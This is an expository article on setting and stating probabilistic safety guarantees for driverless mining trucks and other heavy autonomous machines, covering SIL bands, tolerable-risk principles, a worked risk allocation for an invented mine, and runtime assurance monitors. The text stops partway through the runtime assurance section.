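# Probabilistic safety guarantees for non-deterministic autonomous machines in heavy industry

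## Unpredictable behaviour and probabilistic guarantees

Autonomous machines in heavy industry are trucks, trains, ships and other large vehicles that operate with no driver on board. Most of their danger comes from their mass. A Komatsu 930E haul truck carries 290 tonnes of rock (Power Progress, *Komatsu reaches autonomous mining milestone*, 2026) and needs a long distance to stop when loaded. A probabilistic safety guarantee is a claim that dangerous failures will happen no more often than a stated rate, in stated conditions, with evidence that someone else can check. Engineers have long made such claims about valves, relays and brakes, which wear out at measurable rates. Some newer machines also contain learned components, which are software trained on data instead of programmed with written rules, and nobody can list in advance what that software will do in every situation.

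Bounding a machine's risk does not generally require predicting its behaviour. No one can predict the next throw of a die, yet the chance of ten sixes in a row is easy to calculate. But a die is an easy case, because its mechanism is simple and unchanging and nothing the people around the table do will affect it. None of this is true of a truck in a working pit, so a number for its risk means little without a good knowledge of both the truck and the pit.

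In an invented open-pit mine, driverless trucks share the haul roads with light vehicles and people on foot. Any figures given for this mine are illustrative. Each truck has a protective stop, which halts it before it hits a person or a vehicle. The protective stop is a safety function, which means it brings the truck to a safe state, here standing still with the brakes on, when a hazard arises. Each occasion when the stop is needed is called a demand. The trucks may take different lines through the same bend on different days and still be safe, provided the protective stop works on nearly every demand.

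### Where the unpredictability comes from

Engineers call a system non-deterministic when it may act differently in what looks like the same situation. This can have several causes, which have different consequences for a safety claim.

Some software uses random numbers on purpose. A route planner, for example, may generate random candidate paths across open ground and keep the best one, so two runs from the same spot can produce different paths. Engineers can make the planner produce the same path every time in a test by fixing the seed, the number from which the software generates its random sequence.

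Parallel computing can also give different results for the same input. A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of threads, and the order in which the partial results are added can change from run to run. Because computers round after each step, a different order can give a different total. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding gives 1. Real discrepancies are usually tiny, but if a detector reports a person whenever a score passes 0.5, a change in the last digit can move a borderline score across that threshold. Engineers can often force a fixed order here too, but the computation then runs somewhat slower.

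Engineers cannot make the world outside the computer repeatable. A camera never captures the same image on two passes along the same road. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists distance, low light, fog, smoke and dust storms among the conditions that make the visual signal ambiguous. If dust changes its inputs, even a repeatable program can give different outputs in two situations that an onlooker would call identical.

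People and other machines are harder to account for than random noise because they react to what the autonomous machine does. A grader driver who learns that the trucks always give way may start cutting in front of them. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "naturalistic" variables such as weather, whose frequencies hardly depend on the machine, from "adversarial" ones, whose frequencies shift in response to it. For adversarial variables, it proposes assuming the worst behaviour that law and domain knowledge reasonably allow. The same problem arises within fleets, since teams of robots may adapt or reconfigure (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*).

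Testers can estimate the long-run failure frequency that results from sampling, rounding and sensor noise, because the same system keeps producing the results. Retraining changes the system, so the earlier estimate no longer describes the software in use. *ScenicProver* (2025), which presents a method for verifying systems with learned parts, gives the example of an emergency braking system in which any change invalidates all the earlier tests if the manufacturer tests only the whole system. Operators can't simply refuse to retrain, because a machine that will keep meeting new kinds of object requires continual retraining, according to the National Academies.

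### Repeatability and safety

Software can be repeatable and still unsafe. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that a trained neural network that has stopped learning is deterministic, so it always returns the same output for exactly the same input. Its result for a given image is therefore always right or always wrong. If it misses a person in an image once, it will miss that person every time it receives that image. Nobody knows how it will respond to an image it has never received, and on a moving truck nearly every image is new.

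Such a network still has a probability of failure. Pai defines it by letting the inputs arrive at random:

$$\Pr(f(x)\neq y)=\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr\nolimits_X(x)$$

Here *f* is the network, *x* an input, *y* the correct response to it, and *X* the set of possible inputs. The indicator **1** equals 1 when the network gets *x* wrong and 0 otherwise. Pr(*x*) is the frequency with which *x* occurs in the world, and it is the only source of randomness in the formula. The sum is the total probability of the inputs that the network gets wrong.

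The probability of failure therefore depends on the site as well as the network. Suppose a detector always misses a dust-coated pickup parked against a bank of the same colour at dusk, and makes no other mistake. If one demand in 10,000 looks like that, its probability of failure is 1 in 10,000. If the mine then moves a road and pickups start to park by such a bank every evening, that probability might rise to 1 in 100 with no change to the software. The National Academies describe this as a standard weakness of statistical learning, which keeps the overall error rate low by doing worse on rare cases, so errors increase when those cases become common.

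A randomised algorithm, by contrast, can give different results on the same input and still have a proven error bound. The Miller–Rabin test checks whether a large number is prime by drawing random numbers and running a calculation with each. For any composite number, one round fails to detect that it is composite with probability at most 1/4, so twenty independent rounds all fail with probability at most 4⁻²⁰, less than one in a trillion. Two runs on the same number draw different values and could, very rarely, disagree. The bound still holds for every input because the test's designer controls the source of the randomness. The deterministic network has no such bound, because the randomness that affects its performance comes from the pit.

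### Kinds of failure and how standards count them

Safety engineers divide failures by cause. Random hardware failures come from physical faults such as wear and occur at unpredictable times. The ILO Encyclopaedia contrasts them with systematic faults, which are errors in specification or design that make a system fail when triggered by a particular combination of inputs, an environmental condition, bad sensor data or an operator's mistaken entry. A second brake valve helps against wear, since both valves are unlikely to stick in the same hour, but two computers running the same flawed program will both fail when the same trigger occurs.

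Every mistake of a fixed network is systematic in this sense, so learned components fit awkwardly into established practice, which assigns failure probabilities to hardware and relies on disciplined development for software. Pai writes that the prevailing guidelines in civil aviation deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software and instead require more rigorous development as the consequences of an error grow. He expects regulators to require both rigorous development and a numerical target for learned components.

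Industry mostly takes its numerical measures of safety from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety functions. The standard uses two measures, depending on how often demands are made on the function. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) puts the dividing line at one demand a year. At or below that rate, the function is in low demand mode and the measure is the average probability of failure on demand. Above it, or if the function operates continuously, the measure is the dangerous failure rate, which is the expected number of dangerous failures per hour. An IEC text reproduced in Omron's *What Is The Difference Between Low Demand Mode Of Operation* adds that low demand mode requires demands to come no more than twice as often as proof tests, the periodic checks that uncover hidden faults.

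Each measure has four bands, the safety integrity levels (SILs). The software firm itemis and the instrument maker PR electronics publish the same figures for them:

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
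| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A SIL attaches to one safety function, as itemis stresses, and never to the truck as a whole.

The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, close to the 8,760 hours in a year, and they agree well for hardware. If a valve fails at a constant rate λ and its failures go unnoticed until a full test every *T* hours, its average probability of failure on demand is roughly λ*T*/2. With λ at 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and a yearly test, this probability is about 2.2 × 10⁻³, and the valve falls in SIL 2 by either column.

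A learned detector can work on one demand and miss the next, unlike a component that breaks and stays broken until its next test. Its dangerous failures per hour equal its miss probability times the demands per hour. A detector that misses one demand in 1,000 looks like SIL 2 in the left-hand column. But on a busy road with ten demands a day, it will miss one about every 100 days, or 4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is about forty times worse than the weakest SIL 1 figure on the right. The protective stop on a shared haul road will almost certainly face more than one demand a year, so a claim about its failure probability is incomplete without the demand rate.

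### A bound and the confidence in it

A bound, such as "the protective stop fails on at most one demand in 1,000", is a claim about the truck that is either true or false. Confidence measures how strongly the tests so far support the bound. *ScenicProver* includes both in an imagined braking regulation, which requires a car to keep at least *x* metres from the car ahead "in at least y% of cases with z confidence".

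With a fixed amount of test evidence, an engineer can claim a tighter upper bound on the probability of failure only by accepting lower confidence. If a truck passes 1,000 independent, representative test demands without a failure, the usual statistical calculation supports a bound of about 1 in 333 per demand with 95% confidence. The same tests support a bound of 1 in 1,000 with only 63% confidence. A supplier who quotes the second bound without its confidence level makes the truck look three times safer with no additional evidence.

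*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) handles the trade-off more cautiously. Its four theorems start from an upper bound on the combined probability of false negatives and false positives, and from the prior beliefs the assessor can justify. They then use the least favourable prior to find the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs. The SIL table has no column for confidence, so the same level can be claimed for two trucks on very different amounts of evidence.

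### Machines in service in 2026

Driverless haulage in mines is an established business. CCE Online News describes its typical form as a 300-tonne truck on precisely mapped pit roads. Komatsu says it launched the first commercial system in 2008 and commissioned its 1,000th autonomous ultra-class truck, the largest class, at Nevada Gold Mines in April 2026. EACON's *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (2026) claims over 2,500 trucks automated and 120 million kilometres driven. Skillings, a mining trade publication, reports a possibly later EACON figure of more than 3,000 trucks delivered. Caterpillar (2026) announced an extended agreement with the iron ore producer Fortescue for its sites in Western Australia.

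The companies reported these totals themselves and counted different things, so adding them up would be a mistake. Country figures for July 2025 from the research firm GlobalData, published by Mining Technology, show 2,090 autonomous trucks in China (up from 562 a year earlier), 1,024 in Australia, 344 in Canada and 208 in Chile.

The technology is also moving to smaller and busier sites. Caterpillar will equip two fleets of its 775 trucks with it at plants of the American stone producer Luck Stone (Cassels, 2026, *Luck Stone, Caterpillar expand supply partnership*). Caterpillar says driverless 100-ton trucks have already "safely hauled" more than 2 million tons at Luck Stone's Bull Run quarry (Waldschmidt, 2026, *Caterpillar Previews 5 Autonomous Equipment Lines at CES*). EACON has six converted Komatsu trucks running by day without safety drivers in a gold mine pit in Western Australia.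 Tonnes and kilometres show how much exposure a fleet has had, but they give little evidence of how reliably a protective stop works unless the operator also publishes how many demands arose and how many the function missed.

Ore trains are an easier case because written rules can cover nearly all of the driving. The track fixes the route, and signals and speed limits determine when a train may move and how fast. Rio Tinto has run driverless trains on its private railway in the Pilbara region of Western Australia since 2018.

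On a truck, the division between written rules and learned components is less clear. Written rules suit tasks such as following a mapped road, keeping to a speed limit and waiting for a dispatch system to grant access to a junction. They are unsuited to recognising a person in a camera image, because nobody has managed to specify what a person looks like in pixels. In the National Academies' description of a typical autonomous vehicle, perception uses learned components throughout, while planning and control may be learned, conventional or mixed. Farrell and colleagues describe the choice as a compromise, in which rule-based approaches are often easier to inspect and verify, and learned ones usually scale better.

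Manufacturers disclose little about which decisions follow rules and which depend on training. Caterpillar told Waldschmidt's publication that its autonomy relies on machine learning and computer vision, among other things, with lidar, radar, GPS and cameras as the sensors, but this description does not separate the two kinds of decision. Hitachi and the developer Pronto are adapting existing trucks with what Pitts calls "vision-centric" systems, which probably use learned perception because they rely on cameras. The distinction matters greatly for a safety claim because a network that chooses the smoothest path to the crusher can be wrong repeatedly without hurting anyone, so long as the protective stop does not depend on it.

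### Two positions on learned components

Many safety engineers would keep learned components out of safety functions. The National Academies report that the safety-critical community "is skeptical of using AI models" and that some standards forbid certain uses. These engineers reason that the methods developed over decades to prevent systematic software faults depend on checking a program against a written specification, whereas a learned component has only its training examples. They would let learned software drive a truck as long as a conventional backup controller can always stop it.

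The National Academies also contrast the 5% error rate that counts as excellent on ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that critical subsystems must achieve. They call this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The gap is large, but smaller than the two figures suggest. The first figure is errors per photograph, whereas the failure rates in IEC 61508 are per hour, and a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour would be stricter than even SIL 4, which few functions need. A truck also gets many images of the same person as it approaches. However, those images resemble one another, and a network that misses a person in one is likely to miss them in the next, so the per-image error rates cannot be multiplied together as if they were independent.

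He and colleagues take the other position, that learned components are acceptable if their contribution to risk can be bounded. They define residual risk as the expected failure rate over all the scenarios the machine will meet, weighted by how often each occurs. They accept that the ideal is proof that no scenario leads to failure, but argue that for complex machines in complex places this takes too much computation and forces the machine to be too cautious. They would accept proof that residual risk is below a set threshold, which engineers lower as the system improves. Choosing a tolerable threshold is a problem in itself. Pai's paper illustrates the approach for a single component. An aircraft system has a camera and a network that must spot "no entry" signs while the aircraft taxis. The safety assessment allows 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight from missed signs. An aircraft passes two signs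 on an average flight, so Pai halves the allowance to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign and derives from that how often the network may miss a sign in a single image.

He and colleagues claim that their approach is as reliable as full proof, which seems too strong. Their residual risk depends on scenario frequencies, as Pai's sum does, and they warn that a simulator with the wrong frequencies can badly underestimate risk. The National Academies describe a similar weakness in learned components, which rest on some assumptions that cannot be checked before deployment. The main one is that the component's data covers the ways in which new situations will differ from old ones.

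Excluding learned components also has a drawback. A stop that relies on simple ranging can detect that something is on the road, but it may be unable to tell a person from a boulder or a windblown sheet of plastic, so it must halt the truck for all of them. That may be acceptable on a fenced haul road. But where trucks, pickups and people on foot mix all day, a truck that halts for everything may do little hauling, and the operator will be under pressure to make the stop less sensitive.

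## Setting the tolerable risk and wording the claim

How reliable a protective stop must be depends on how much risk the people on the haul road should bear. That is a judgement about what is fair and what safety is worth, so testing cannot settle it. Companies and regulators usually start from one of four principles: capping the risk to any one person, reducing risk until further measures would cost far too much, comparing the machine with a human driver, or adopting a technical figure shared across an industry. Manufacturers still have to make this choice under European product law. Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) note in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* that the EU's Machinery Regulation and AI Act state only general safety objectives and leave the technical details to standards.

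### Limits on individual risk

Individual risk is the chance that a particular person dies in a given year from the hazards around them. The best-known limits come from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). They grew out of a debate about nuclear power, and HSE issued its first document on tolerable risk in 1988. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (HSE, 2001) extends the approach to industry in general. It treats a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year as unacceptable for all but exceptional groups of workers. For members of the public, who have not chosen the risk, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. HSE considers a risk below 1 in a million a year "broadly acceptable". Between these levels, people may tolerate a risk for its benefits if the employer keeps it as low as reasonably practicable.

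The main argument for a limit is fairness. If everyone has a right to some minimum protection, no amount of ore can justify exposing one surveyor to more risk than the limit allows. A limit also gives engineers a number from which to derive requirements. Critics reply, as HSE acknowledges, that limits lead assessors to assume unrealistic worst cases, so companies spend heavily on risks that were already small.

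The opposite complaint, that the limits are too lax, seems more serious for mining. HSE admits that its limits "rarely bite", and the annual death rate in British mining and quarrying in 1999/2000 was 1 in 14,564. That rate could rise tenfold and still meet the limit for workers.

The limit also covers everything that might kill a worker, so one kind of collision can account for only part of it. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way to derive a figure for a single hazard in process plants. The method divides the workers' limit of 1 in 1,000 a year by ten, assuming that a person faces about ten hazards of similar size. It then takes the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between the resulting 1 in 10,000 and the broadly acceptable 1 in a million, which gives 1 in 100,000 a year.

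The invented mine adopts this figure as its target for a light-vehicle driver's death in a collision with a truck. With 100 such drivers, the target allows one death in 1,000 years on average. Both steps of the conversion are open to dispute. Stanley and colleagues call the factor of ten a very generic rule of thumb, and they suggest that new projects aim for the broadly acceptable line instead. A mine that has just bought driverless trucks looks like a new project, and a target of 1 in a million would make every requirement derived below ten times stricter.

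Individual risk does not reflect how many people could die in one accident, and that number matters more for trains and ships than for trucks. HSE therefore has a separate criterion for a major industrial site, where it regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

### Reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable

British law also requires employers to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, however low it already is. In practice an employer must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

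Suppose the invented mine could halve the risk to its light-vehicle drivers by fitting a second set of sensors to all 40 trucks. If the mine only just meets its target, the sensors would prevent 0.0005 deaths a year, or 0.01 deaths over twenty years. At an illustrative $10 million per death prevented, this benefit is worth $100,000, or $2,500 per truck. If "grossly disproportionate" means ten times the benefit, the mine should pay up to $25,000 per truck.

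This principle maintains pressure to improve a machine that has already met its limit, and it directs money to the measures that save the most lives. But alone it sets no upper limit on risk. HSE objects that some risks are too high for society to accept whatever the cost of reducing them, so it combines the cost test with its limits.

The test is also hard to apply to learned components. The calculation above depends on knowing that the sensors halve the risk, but the risk reduction from a new detector is usually unknown. HSE's usual shortcut is to compare a site with established good practice, which hardly exists yet for learned safety functions. The result also depends on who is counted. HSE expects an assessment to include other workers and the public as well as the employer's own staff, so a mine that leaves out contractors will undervalue every measure that protects them.

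### Comparison with a human driver

Many people would accept a driverless truck if it were safer than the manned truck it replaces. This comparison is easy to explain and covers every kind of mistake, including those that engineers find hard to classify, but it is difficult to choose which human driver to use as the baseline.

The UK Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes three standards that the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland offered for self-driving road vehicles: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. Respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but on little else. The department now proposes the "careful and competent" driver, and a draft UN regulation on automated driving uses nearly the same words. This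 standard is higher than that of the average driver because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

But the department's consultations produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving. People described it in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, and seldom in terms of accident rates. An examiner can judge behaviour on a test drive, but cannot use it to derive a failure probability for a protective stop. A mine may also have had only one fatal collision in twenty years, or none, which is too few to establish a baseline for human drivers.

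A fall in expected deaths can also hide risk that has moved from one group to another. Suppose the invented mine once had 160 truck drivers, each with a 4 in 100,000 chance a year of dying at the wheel, for instance by rolling over or going off the edge of a dump. It also had 100 light-vehicle drivers, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying in a collision with a truck. Expected deaths came to 0.0074 a year. The mine then switches to driverless trucks, but these detect light vehicles less reliably, and the risk to each light-vehicle driver triples. Expected deaths fall to 0.003 a year. The mine can truthfully report a 60% reduction in expected deaths, although everyone who still works on the haul road is at greater risk.

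HSE has dealt with this problem outside mining. In the late 1990s the yearly risk of death from domestic gas, averaged over the population of Great Britain, was about 1 in 1.5 million. That is below the broadly acceptable level, but HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords skipped cheap safety checks and put their tenants at greater risk.

The size of a group matters too. In an example from Stanley and colleagues, an accident kills six of a site's 30 operators and four of its eight maintenance technicians. More operators die, but each technician's risk from this accident is two and a half times that of each operator.

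The obvious remedy is to report results for each group separately. The Department for Transport cites research of this kind by Waymo, the American robotaxi company. Waymo claims 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers have, and 82% fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists. These are one company's figures for city streets and do not measure risk on haul roads, but a mine could publish the same breakdown. If it also applies its limit to each group, an improvement for truck drivers cannot offset a deterioration for surveyors.

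### Fixed targets in European rail

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) sets numerical targets for failures of electronic equipment on European railways. A supplier need not reduce a risk further once it has shown that the failure is rare enough and has met some conditions on how it develops and integrates the equipment. For a failure that could lead directly to an accident with many deaths, the target is at most 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. If the accident would typically affect very few people and kill at least one, the target is 10⁻⁷. "Directly" means that nothing else has to go wrong. When other barriers stand between the failure and the accident, the supplier may use a less demanding target if it can show the same level of safety.

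Aviation uses similar numbers, and its accident history helps to explain them. According to *Regulatory Article 1230*, a British military airworthiness rule, technical causes historically led to about one crash in every 10 million flying hours, and a large commercial aircraft has about 100 failure conditions. Dividing this rate equally among them gives 10⁻⁹ per flying hour for each.

A fixed target gives designers certainty, and a supplier that meets it in one EU country can have its risk assessment recognised in the others. But the targets are optional. According to a guide by the EU Agency for Railways, ERA (2022), a company may instead follow a code of practice or compare its system with a similar one already in use. Mining also has codes of practice, including Western Australia's for autonomous mining.

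The rail targets have a large gap when applied to a learned detector. ERA applies them only to random hardware failures and holds that systematic failures, which include every mistake of a fixed network, cannot be quantified. A supplier could meet the 10⁻⁷ target with reliable cameras and processors even if the network running on them fails to recognise a person in a grey jacket.

Some researchers think the gap can be closed. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) estimates the probability that a trained network misclassifies an obstacle, and uses it to calculate a hazard rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour for driverless freight trains. The design has three detection units with two channels each, and the train falls back to a safe state unless all three units agree. The result requires the channels to fail independently,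 which is a demanding assumption when the same fog can affect all of them. It also holds only up to 120 km/h, because nobody has published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection on faster trains.

*Preparatory steps towards a CSM Review* (Michiels and Spanhoff, 2025) reports that only a small minority of companies understand the wider rail method well and apply it correctly. The full process is compulsory only for "significant" changes, so companies put their effort into arguing that a change is not significant, and fewer than 5% of changes are classed as significant. Much of this evidence comes from a small 2017 survey, though the agency considers the survey's conclusions still mostly valid.

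### From a yearly target to the protective stop

The invented mine starts from the limit on individual risk, because that protects each driver and yields a number. Its 40 trucks run for 6,000 hours a year each, or 240,000 truck-hours in total. Each of the 100 light-vehicle drivers has about 2,000 encounters with a truck in a year, or roughly ten per shift, and half of all collisions kill the driver. All these figures are illustrative. If *p* is the probability of a collision in one encounter, a driver's yearly risk of death is 2,000 × *p* × 0.5. Setting this equal to the target of 1 in 100,000 gives:

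$$p=\frac{10^{-5}}{2{,}000\times 0.5}=10^{-8}$$

No one could demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in 100 million encounters for a single piece of equipment, least of all a learned one. But a collision at this mine requires three successive failures, so the mine can divide the requirement among three layers of protection. Starting from 200,000 encounters a year across the site, the split works like this:

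| Layer | Task | Permitted failures | Events left per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic separation | Keep trucks and light vehicles apart | 1 in 1,000 encounters | 200 conflicts |
| Planner | Give way to the light vehicle | 1 in 100 conflicts | 2 demands on the stop |
| Protective stop | Halt the truck before impact | 1 in 1,000 demands | 0.002 collisions |

The three probabilities multiply to 10⁻⁸. The mine can expect one collision in 500 years and one death in 1,000 years, which matches the target for 100 drivers. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one is the chance that a layer fails when the earlier layers have already failed, because a single dust cloud may make all three fail. The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that every encounter would end in a collision if no layer acted, since a driver might swerve.

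Many other splits would give the same product. The mine sets the planner a modest target of giving way in 99 conflicts out of 100, because the planner is likely to contain much of the learned and unpredictable software. Without traffic separation, the protective stop would face 2,000 demands a year and could fail on no more than one in a million.

With all three layers in place, the stops face about two demands a year across the fleet, or about one every twenty years on any one truck. The stop on a single truck is therefore in low demand mode, and its 1 in 1,000 probability of failure on demand lies on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Treating the whole fleet's stops as one function would put that function in high demand mode.

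Because demands are so rare, normal operation also provides almost no evidence. The fleet would take 500 years to encounter 1,000 real demands, so most of the evidence must come from deliberate tests.

The low number of demands depends on a prediction of how people will behave. If drivers begin to ignore road closures and traffic separation fails ten times as often, the protective stops will be needed twenty times a year. The risk to each driver will then rise to 1 in 10,000, even if the stops are as reliable as claimed.

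These figures do not cover people on foot or passengers in pickups, who need their own calculations. Some drivers may also have far more encounters than the typical driver. Someone who delivers fuel to the trucks and has 10,000 encounters a year carries five times the target risk, so the mine should check the most exposed driver as well as the typical one.

### Choosing the unit of exposure

A failure rate needs a denominator, and the choice of denominator affects how safe a machine looks. The table shows the same rate, 0.002 collisions a year, in five units, assuming for illustration that the fleet hauls 100 million tonnes a year.

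| Unit | Collisions per unit | A change that lowers the figure without making the trucks safer |
|---|---|---|
| Truck-hour | 8.3 × 10⁻⁹ | Run more hours at night, when few light vehicles are out |
| Encounter | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | Count more distant passes as encounters |
| Tonne hauled | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | Shorten the haul, so that each trip takes less time |
| Driver-year | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Spread the same driving over more drivers |
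| Mine-year | 2 × 10⁻³ | Split the site in two and report each half |

The figure per tonne is the least informative, although it looks the most impressive. Tonnage doesn't measure people's exposure to risk, and a mine that opens a closer dump can double its tonnage without changing how its trucks behave around pickups.

The hourly figure is more respectable but can mislead badly. The protective stop fails on one demand in 1,000, but traffic separation and the planner make it so rarely needed that the collision rate is 8.3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. That rate falls in the SIL 4 band, so a supplier might be tempted to advertise the stop itself as SIL 4.

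A rate per hour also doesn't account for how many people are nearby. Suppose the mine applied the rail target of 10⁻⁷ per operating hour to truck collisions. Over 240,000 truck-hours a year, this would allow 0.024 collisions and 0.012 deaths. With 100 drivers, each would face an annual risk of 1.2 in 10,000, twelve times the mine's target. If the same number of deaths were spread across 1,000 drivers, the hourly rate would come close to meeting the mine's target.

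Encounters are a better unit for this hazard because a collision can only happen during one. The supplier and the mine must agree on a definition, for example that an encounter begins when a truck and a light vehicle come within 50 metres of each other on the same road. They also need to record how many encounters each driver has. If a new road layout doubles the number to 4,000, every driver's risk doubles, even if the trucks still meet their target of 10⁻⁸ per encounter.

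The person in the pickup cares about risk per driver-year, but a company can reduce it by hiring more drivers. If 200 drivers instead of 100 share the same 200,000 encounters, each driver's risk is halved, but the expected number of deaths at the mine stays the same. Publishing expected deaths alongside individual risk would reveal this.

The period over which a risk is stated also affects how large it sounds. The Open University mentions a hypothetical 70-year lifetime as an alternative to a single year. A risk of 1 in 100,000 a year adds up to about 1 in 2,500 over a 40-year career.

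### Wording the claim

If a supplier tells the mine that its trucks are "99.9% safe", the claim could mean either of two things, and the collision rates they imply differ by a factor of 100,000. If it means that 99.9% of encounters pass without a collision, the mine can expect 200 collisions a year, enough to kill 100 drivers. If it means that the protective stop works on 99.9% of demands, the mine can expect one collision in 500 years.

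In their model safety arguments for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) observe that a top-level claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for evidence to support or refute directly. They make such claims more precise step by step. The claim for the protective stop needs eight details, shown with example wording on the right.

| Part of the claim | What "99.9% safe" leaves open | Repaired line |
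|---|---|---|
| Harmful event | Safe from what? | The protective stop fails to halt the truck before it hits a light vehicle |
| Unit of exposure | 99.9% of what? | Per demand, meaning each time the truck would otherwise hit the vehicle |
| Bound | Is this a limit or an average? | At most 1 in 1,000 |
| Confidence | How strong is the evidence? | With 95% confidence |
| Operating conditions | Where, and in what weather? | On this pit's mapped haul roads, at up to 40 km/h, with at least 100 m visibility and no ice |
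| Software version | Which truck? | Detection software 4.2, with the sensors and brakes used in the tests |
| Period | Until when? | For twelve months, or until the software, sensors or brakes change |
| Assumptions | What must others do? | Test demands resemble real ones; crews clean the sensors every shift; the fleet faces at most two demands a year |

A claim that a machine is "sufficiently reliable" can be too vague to assess. Wolny and colleagues describe this problem in a published method that breaks down a claim of sufficient safety into claims about sufficiently good training data and a sufficiently correct model. How good the data must be depends on how correct the model is, so nobody can assess either claim separately.

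The third line matters because readers often mistake an upper bound for a measurement. The Open University warns that the true risk behind a "one in a million" figure is probably lower and could be zero. The claim here would still be true if the stop failed on only one demand in 5,000.

Existing claims depend heavily on their operating conditions. An earlier issue of the British military rule, *RA1230*, limits aircraft losses from technical faults to one in a million flying hours, but only within the conditions "used for the Airworthiness demonstration". The 120 km/h limit on the freight trains restricts the claim about them in the same way. Narrowing the conditions makes a claim easier to support, so it is tempting to narrow them too far. A claim that excludes dust may be sound, but in a dry pit it would apply to few working days, and on the rest the mine would have to park the trucks or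 run them without a guarantee.

Each assumption needs an owner, because the supplier controls only some of them. The supplier can guarantee the software version, but only the mine can ensure that the cameras are kept clean and that drivers respect road closures. A European rail rule requires the supplier to record the conditions for safe integration and pass them to whoever is responsible for demonstrating that the integration is safe.

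The repaired claim covers only one of the three layers, so the mine needs similar claims for traffic separation and the planner. If the mine has 95% confidence in each bound separately, its confidence that all three hold may be as low as 85%. It must then either ask for stronger evidence on each layer or quote the lower confidence for the target of 10⁻⁸ per encounter.

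## Limiting what the unpredictable part can do

At the invented mine, the planner is allowed to fail to give way in one conflict out of 100, but the protective stop is allowed to fail on only one demand in 1,000. This division works only if nothing the planner does can keep the stop from braking the truck. Engineers usually try to ensure this with runtime assurance, in which a simple device supervises a complicated one while the machine is running. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers test new, complex controllers on critical equipment without endangering it.

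The idea now appears in guidance for industry. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers both conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment and AI used inside safety functions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends using runtime assurance alongside testing and proof when a learned system cannot be completely verified.

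### Checking each command

Simplex has three parts: a capable controller that nobody has verified, a simple backup controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them. On the mine's trucks the planner is the unverified controller. The backup cuts the power and applies the brakes. Together, the monitor and the backup make up the protective stop. Ten times a second, they do the following:

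1. The planner proposes a speed and a steering angle.
2. The monitor estimates where the truck and nearby vehicles are, and calculates where the truck would be a tenth of a second later if it followed the proposal.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup could still halt the truck safely from there.
4. If it could, the command goes to the motors and steering. If not, the monitor discards the command and the backup brakes.

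The check covers more than the command itself because a harmless command can still leave too little room to brake afterwards. The safety envelope is the set of positions, speeds and loads from which the backup can still succeed. Suppose a truck at 50 km/h needs 62.1 m to stop and a pickup is parked 65 m ahead. The truck covers 1.4 m in each cycle, so the monitor lets it continue for two more cycles, until the pickup is 62.2 m away. Another cycle would leave only 60.8 m, so the backup brakes and the truck stops about 10 cm from the pickup. A real design would add a margin.

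A weak backup gives a small envelope, which leaves the planner little freedom even when it is driving well. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, enlarge the envelope for mobile robots by switching among several verified backups according to the situation. They also note that safety filters, an alternative that adjusts each command instead of switching controllers, can chatter, with corrections flipping rapidly back and forth. Chattering would strain the brakes of a loaded truck.

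### Bounding risk without predicting the planner

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a theoretical draft, work out when such a guarantee holds for any controller at all, even one that is trying to cause an accident. Their bound is:

$$\Pr(\text{violation})\le \Gamma+\sum_t \varepsilon_t+\eta$$

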